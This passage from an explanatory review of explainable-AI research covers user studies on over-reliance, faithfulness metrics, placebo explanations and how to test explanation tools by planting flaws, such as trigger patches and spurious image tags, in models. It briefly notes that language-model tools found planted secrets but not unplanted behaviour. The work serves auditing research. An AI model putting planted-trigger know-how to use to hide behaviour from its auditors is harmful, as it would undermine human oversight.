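In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference in small or medium-sized mazes but reduced over-reliance in the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium-sized mazes too, so their theory did not predict exactly how hard a task has to be for the explanation to help. The overall pattern still fits the theory, because a small maze takes little effort to solve even without help, while following a marked path through a huge one is much easier than finding the way out.

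In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, for example when participants saw a highlighted path instead of a list of steps such as "left, up, right". It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

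Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore have good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable. But a path through a maze is an unusually helpful explanation because it works almost like a proof. Anyone who follows it to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the answer is right, however the AI found it. A list of SHAP contributions doesn't give a bank employee a similar way to check a credit score. The contributions can add up exactly to a low score even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. Real heatmaps can have the same problem. Müller found several studies in which they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions.

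Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for the explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so they were not significantly more accurate overall than people working without an AI.

### Does a better faithfulness score mean better understanding?

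Developers often choose between explanation methods by their scores on computational metrics of faithfulness. Colin and colleagues tested whether scores on one such metric, deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, predicted how much each method helped their participants. They found no clear relationship. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores.

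The weaknesses of the deletion metric described in an earlier section might explain this. The researchers also had only six methods to compare in each task. But others have found mismatches too. Müller concludes that computational metrics typically disagree with the results of user studies, and Baer and colleagues describe an experiment on ImageNet photographs in which the best of three heatmap methods depended on whether they were judged by metrics, performance or people's own ratings.

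Such results are hard to interpret when the experiment uses photographs. People can recognise a dog without help and will often expect the model to recognise it too, so they can predict many of its answers even if the heatmap is nonsense. They may also notice when a heatmap is obviously wrong and ignore it. According to Baer and colleagues, participants in one image experiment often succeeded even though the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Heatmap methods also differ in sharpness and complexity, so people may do better with one because it is easier to read, not because it is more faithful. If two methods have nearly equal faithfulness scores, an experiment may be too small to detect any effect of the difference.

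Other researchers avoided the last two problems by comparing correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In a task about architectural styles, people shown wrong explanations also did worse when they later worked alone. But these experiments measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, not how well they understood the AI. They also compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, while real explanations vary in how faithful they are.

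### Explanations that are 100, 85, 70 or 55% correct

Baer and colleagues therefore designed a task in which neither common sense nor good eyesight would help. In their 2026 experiment, 200 people with university degrees saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak somewhere on each class A line and a valley somewhere on each class B line. The added peak or valley took up 15% of the line, and the rest contained random peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to see which one indicated the class.

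A heatmap over the line showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that the line's direction there mattered, and then see whether it rose or fell. They learned the AI's answer after each prediction for the first 20 lines, but not for the next 20, which counted towards the result.

The researchers simulated the AI instead of using a real one. They defined its answer by the peak or valley they had added, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be. They then shifted the highlighted area sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct area, and showed each participant heatmaps from only one of these levels. Apart from the highlight's position, the heatmaps looked alike at every level.

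| How correct the heatmaps were | Participants | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones. The result for 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive, since people with those could plausibly have done anywhere from 15 points worse to 2 points better than people with fully correct ones. The researchers detected no difference between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

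Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100% correct, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. A steady decline fits the averages about as well. People with 70% correct heatmaps already performed close to chance, so they could not get much worse. In an easier task, the drop from 70% to 55% might also matter.

Individual scores are more revealing than the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others did little better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75%. The errors seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmaps, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting.

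So more than half of the participants with perfect explanations still fell short of 80%. The researchers don't know why. When asked what the AI was using, a few people described only the coloured areas and not the shape of the line, so they may not have understood what the heatmap was for. Even people who predicted well didn't always seem to understand the rule. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern and two found no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

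The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a heatmap that is 70% correct is useless or misleads people by drawing their attention to the wrong part of the line. Its correctness levels also can't be translated into scores on other metrics, which means nobody can say whether a popular method such as GradCAM is closer to 70% or 95% correct in this sense. The simulated AI was always right, so participants never had to separate what the AI did from what it should have done.

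Still, this is the most direct evidence so far on whether faithfulness matters to people, and it suggests that large errors matter. Neither this evidence nor Colin and colleagues' comparison of existing methods gives developers reason to expect that a slightly better faithfulness score will help anyone.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a model is easier than testing them, but their answers don't reliably show what they can do. In the 2026 experiment, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those with 70% correct heatmaps and 37% of those with 55% correct heatmaps, although both groups were barely better than chance at predicting the AI's answers.

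Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five qualities of the explanations, such as how complete and how helpful they were. People who rated one quality highly usually rated the others highly too, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.83. The ratings' correlations with accuracy averaged no more than 0.24. They were 0.28 to 0.43 for fully correct heatmaps but mostly close to zero for faulty ones, where people most needed to know that they had misunderstood. The ratings may therefore mainly reflect a general impression of the explanation.

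Ratings are no more reliable in decision tasks. For the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations selected by an expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. The intensive-care doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions. In the experiment that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

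## What would an adequate test look like, and can the gap be closed?

To show that an explanation method works, researchers have to let people use it on a question whose right answer the researchers know, because ratings and convincing pictures can't show this. For example, they can build a flaw into a model and see whether people using the method find it.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images. Suppose a company sells a heatmap tool and promises that it will reveal such irrelevant cues. A complete test of the tool can be based on her case.

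### Planting the flaw

The researchers should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, they might predict that engineers who check the model with the tool will name the tag as a problem more often than engineers who check it without the tool. If they claimed only that the tool "helps engineers understand the model", they could present almost any result as a success.

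They then add the tag to every training image in one category, such as "severe arthritis", and train a model on these images. The model might still ignore the tag, and then a heatmap that didn't mark it would be correct. To rule this out, Adebayo and colleagues take images without the tag that the model puts in other categories, add the tag, and see what happens:

spurious score = share of these images that move to the tagged category

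A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue tested.

Realistic flaws are often weaker than this. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that recognises objects. A smiley face pasted onto a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The four triggers that may be the most realistic were ordinary objects already in the photographs, and they worked only 31% to 43% of the time. For such triggers, a fairer test of a tool would use only photographs where the trigger changed the network's answer.

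The test also needs a second model that doesn't use the tag. Otherwise, a tool that marked the tag on every X-ray would get a perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues found this to be a real risk when they compared heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a dog-breed task, the gradient method's maps scored 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the sound one, so they matched the ideal map slightly better when the model wasn't using the tag. For the other three methods, the flawed model's maps scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07.

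Casper and colleagues ran a similar check on 16 attribution methods, using images that contained a trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than an edge detector did.

### Users who don't know what to look for

The participants should be people who would use the tool at work, in this case engineers who check medical models. Students might miss a flaw that an engineer would notice, or the reverse. The researchers also must not mention the tag to the participants, because a tool that helps people confirm a flaw they already suspect may not help them find one they don't.

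An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows why it isn't enough for a heatmap to mark the right place. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that went with them, so it had clearly learned to rely on the backgrounds, and the heatmaps did mark them. In a related task, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. They rated their willingness to recommend each model on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods. With the third method, it was 3, the same as for a sound model.

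Everyone in that experiment saw heatmaps, so it can't show how suspicious people would have been without them. The 2022 experiment, with 200 people, included a group that saw only the model's predictions. It also told some participants about possible irrelevant cues and kept others in the dark. About half of the participants had trained a model before. These are their median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
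|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who didn't know about the cue. That seems slightly harsh, because people with heatmaps rated the flawed model 3, while people without them rated it 4. The heatmaps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The only group that rejected it had been told about the cue and used TCAV, which requires the user to name the concept to test, such as "tag".

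A lower rating also doesn't show that someone has found the flaw, since people can distrust a model for the wrong reason. A better test would be to ask the engineers what is wrong with the model and count how many mention the tag.

Heatmaps have a basic limitation when the cue is unknown. If the engineer happens to look only at X-rays without the tag, no heatmap can mark it. Even on images with the cue, all the heatmap methods did poorly when the cue was a blurred background instead of a visible object. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

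Feature synthesis avoids part of the problem by generating images that make the model give a chosen answer, so the user doesn't need examples that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven such methods on their 12 triggers and judged that the methods did more than heatmaps while using less information, but still had much room for improvement.

### Placebo explanations

Engineers might find the tag more often with heatmaps than without because a colourful picture makes them look at the X-ray for longer, not because of what the heatmaps show. Researchers can check this by giving another group the empty placebo explanations mentioned earlier.

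The idea comes from an experiment in which Langer and colleagues asked people at a library's copy machine to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copy machine.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight, and the app recommended a salad for lunch even though she disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten learned that the app used the details to work out the mother's calorie and nutrient needs.

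| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt the app's explanations made the algorithm more understandable (median, 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebos explained almost nothing, yet eight of the ten people who got them agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. The groups were so small that the difference in salads could be chance. All the participants had a background in IT, and choosing lunch for an imaginary person involves little risk.

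Empty or false explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Researchers therefore can't assume they know the size or even the direction of the placebo effect, which is another reason to include a placebo group.

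For the X-ray tool, the placebo could be the output of an edge detector, shown in the same colours as the real heatmaps. If engineers find the tag just as often with the placebo, the heatmaps' information about the model made no measurable difference.

Casper and colleagues point out that manually studying how a model handles a dataset may work as well as an explanation method, or better. The engineers without the tool should therefore get the same amount of time as those with it, and be free to look through the X-rays and the model's mistakes. Otherwise the study might credit the tool with improvements that came from the extra time.

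### Unanswerable questions and group sizes

After the engineers have examined the model, the researchers should ask them questions that the tool can't answer. For example, a heatmap that shows only importance might mark the tag, but it doesn't show whether the tag makes a diagnosis of arthritis more or less likely. Engineers who are asked which it does should answer "cannot tell from this explanation". Without such questions, the researchers would miss cases where engineers misread the explanation, and might count lucky guesses as understanding. The test should also include answerable questions, so that nobody can do well by always choosing "cannot tell".

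The researchers also need to decide how many participants they need before they start. Suppose they expect 30% of engineers to find the tag without the tool and want to detect a rise to 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need about 90 engineers in each group. With 15 in each group, they would detect it only about one time in five, and might wrongly conclude that the tool is useless.

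Deciding on the analysis in advance prevents the opposite mistake, which is concluding that a useless tool works. A team could compare the groups on many measures, such as whether they found the tag, how they rated the model and how long they took. With ten independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a useless tool has a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference.

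### Flaws that nobody planted

Passing this test would not prove that the tool finds real flaws. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers particularly strongly, and they don't consider finding these triggers sufficient evidence that a tool is useful.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and others ran a similar test on text classifiers in 2021 and found that whether an attribution method succeeded depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. In more recent work on language models, described in an earlier section, natural language autoencoders did well on planted secrets but didn't help predict what caused behaviour that nobody had planted.

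So a tool that misses a strong planted flaw has probably failed, and one that finds it should then be tested on a harder case. For the X-ray tool, that could mean giving engineers a model with a flaw that developers discovered by accident and that the engineers haven't heard about.

### Telling people what an explanation leaves out

Unanswerable questions can also show whether a remedy for gap-filling works, such as pairing explanations that make up for each other's omissions. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that the second explanation should add information without much repetition, but share enough context for people to connect the two. By these standards, an attribution goes well with a counterfactual for the same person, while a list of the model's decision rules would largely repeat what the counterfactual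 shows.

But in the later interviews about the credit limit, people often kept their misreadings even when shown several explanations. In 2026, Xuan and colleagues therefore tested a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that corrects a misreading before presenting another explanation. If someone looking at the ICE curves used in the interviews asks which input mattered most, the chatbot replies that each curve varies one input and keeps the others fixed, so it can't show how much an input contributed to the current score. It then presents a SHAP attribution, which can show this. A language model interprets the questions, but ordinary software calculates the explanations, and the researchers wrote the notes on what each method can and can't show.

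They tested it with 316 people, again using applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw either attributions or response curves for two applicants. A third got only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. Another third could also ask a limited version of the chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question but didn't offer another explanation. The rest had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

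Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. The explanation contained enough information to answer four of the questions, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Told its limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
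| Attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Attribution, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Response curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

The totals for attributions don't quite match the other figures. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the total should be 44.3% in the first column and 71.6% in the last, instead of 49.3% and 76.0%. The improvement is about 27 percentage points either way.

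The totals are also less informative than they look, because someone who always answered "cannot tell" would score 60%, more than either group that had only the explanation. But the Navigator groups also scored about 13 points higher on the answerable questions, with both kinds of explanation, so their improvement didn't come only from answering "cannot tell" more often.

This is good evidence that people can learn to notice what an explanation leaves out. Just telling people about the limits helped more than the earlier doubts about disclaimers would suggest, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned a limit only when it applied to someone's question. But even with the full Navigator, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

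It's hard to say what caused the improvement in the trial, partly because people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the others, so some of their advantage may come from extra practice. A placebo group that spent the same time with an ordinary chatbot would have shown how much. Time can't explain why the full Navigator did better than the limited version, since those groups took almost equally long.

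The trial also had no group whose chatbot offered a second explanation without first pointing out the limits of the original. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the approach had not worked reliably in the interviews, which had only nine participants. The second explanation alone might account for much of the benefit.

The researchers wrote the chatbot's notes partly from misreadings they had seen in the interviews, and most of the test questions covered the same topics. So participants may have remembered that response curves don't show importance without becoming any better at spotting gaps in an unfamiliar kind of explanation. They also took the test right after using the chatbot, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

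Finally, all the participants worked on the same credit scenario, and 71% said they were less than moderately familiar with AI. The trial doesn't show whether the Navigator would help the data scientists who misread charts in earlier experiments, or whether better answers would lead to better decisions.

### What it would cost to trust a metric

Researchers can't run a trial with people for every new explanation method. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose using experiments with people to find out which computational metrics can replace such trials. Researchers would choose one task, such as spotting that an X-ray model relies on an irrelevant cue, and measure how well people do it with different explanation methods. If a metric predicts which methods help most, others could use it to compare new methods for that task. Until then, the idea that a property such as faithfulness or stability matters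 for the task would be only a hypothesis.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) takes a step in this direction. It introduces new faithfulness tests, uses them to choose between explanation methods for a model with a known irrelevant cue, and compares the test results with how well the methods reveal the cue.

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't estimate what this would cost, but the Navigator trial gives a rough idea. Its 320 recruits received $6.10 each. At that rate, comparing ten explanation methods with 53 people per method would cost $3,233, not counting fees and the researchers' time. If the participants were engineers who charged $100 an hour and took half an hour each, it would cost $26,500.

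With only ten methods, a metric's correlation with people's performance would have to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant, and with the six in Colin and colleagues' comparison, it would have to reach 0.81. A metric that predicts success at finding tags might also fail for another task, so researchers would have to pay for a new study for each task. The cost would still be small for a field that publishes hundreds of papers a year on new methods, as long as researchers share the results instead of each validating their own metric.

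### Why not just validate the model?

Perhaps people don't need explanations if they know a model works. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They want developers to validate medical models rigorously, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explanations.

The X-ray model supports their side. At a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the model would probably be less accurate, which people could notice without a heatmap. Once an engineer suspects the tag, she can add it to some images and see whether the outputs change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues checked their models. Heatmaps helped least when nobody yet suspected the tag, which is when they would be most valuable.

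London made a related argument in 2019 that it would be a double standard to demand explanations from AI when doctors often use treatments that work for unknown reasons. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of 44 publications, found that 17 argue that explanations are an ethical requirement and 27 argue that they are not, though some of the 27 say it depends on the context.

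Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanations, because they can require both. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often don't represent the patients doctors later treat. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial starts. As for unexplained treatments, Cinà and colleagues point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because people need to know how a complex tool can fail.

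Their point about cost is fair, but discarding models this way only works if the explanations are faithful and people read them correctly. The gradient maps pointed to the tag even in a sound model, so they could lead a developer to discard a good model. Cinà and colleagues accept that people misread explanations, and compare this to the misuse of p-values, which hasn't led scientists to give up significance tests. They recommend training. The Navigator trial gives some support for this, though only for laypeople and simple charts.

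The two sides disagree less about using explanations to find faults. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems. An explanation can suggest what to check, and the engineer can then test it by changing the input. For example, validation might show that the X-ray model fails at a second hospital but not why. A heatmap that marks the tag could save her a long search for the cause.

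Validation can't replace an explanation when someone needs to challenge a decision. Suppose the refused loan applicant has $14,000 in her account, but the bank has recorded $4,000 by mistake. The bank's model could be 99% accurate and still refuse her. If the bank gave her a counterfactual showing that $14,000 would have been enough, she would immediately see that something was wrong. This is also why accuracy alone doesn't satisfy the American rules on credit refusals or the European court's ruling on automated credit assessments, both described earlier.

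*“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explanations when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. Members of the public may disagree. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two citizens' juries considered AI for kidney transplants, strokes, recruitment and criminal justice, and gave accuracy more weight relative to explanations in the medical cases than in the others. But the witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. Jurors might have valued explanations more if they had heard from a rejected job applicant.

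Rudin's answer to this dispute is to build models that people can read. A bank with a readable formula can validate it like any other model and also give the applicant the real reasons for its decision. Such a model isn't necessarily less accurate. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine learning methods, and they agree that developers should use simple models where possible. For credit scores and tables of patient data, it makes sense to try a readable model before testing a post-hoc method.

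This option doesn't exist for large language models, and readable models still need some of the same testing. People in the 2023 experiment misread complete models too, so a bank that publishes its formula should check what applicants think it means.
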